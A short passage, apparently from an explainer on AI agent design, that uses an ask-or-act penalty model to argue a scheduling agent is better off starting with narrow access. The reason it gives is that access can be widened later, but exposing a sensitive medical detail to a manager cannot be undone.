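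The ask-or-act model assigns a penalty of 0.5 to each interruption. If the agent had to ask for more access on one scheduling request in ten, starting with narrow access would carry an average penalty of 0.05 per request. The user can give the agent more access later, but can't undo a disclosure once the manager has seen the word "oncology".
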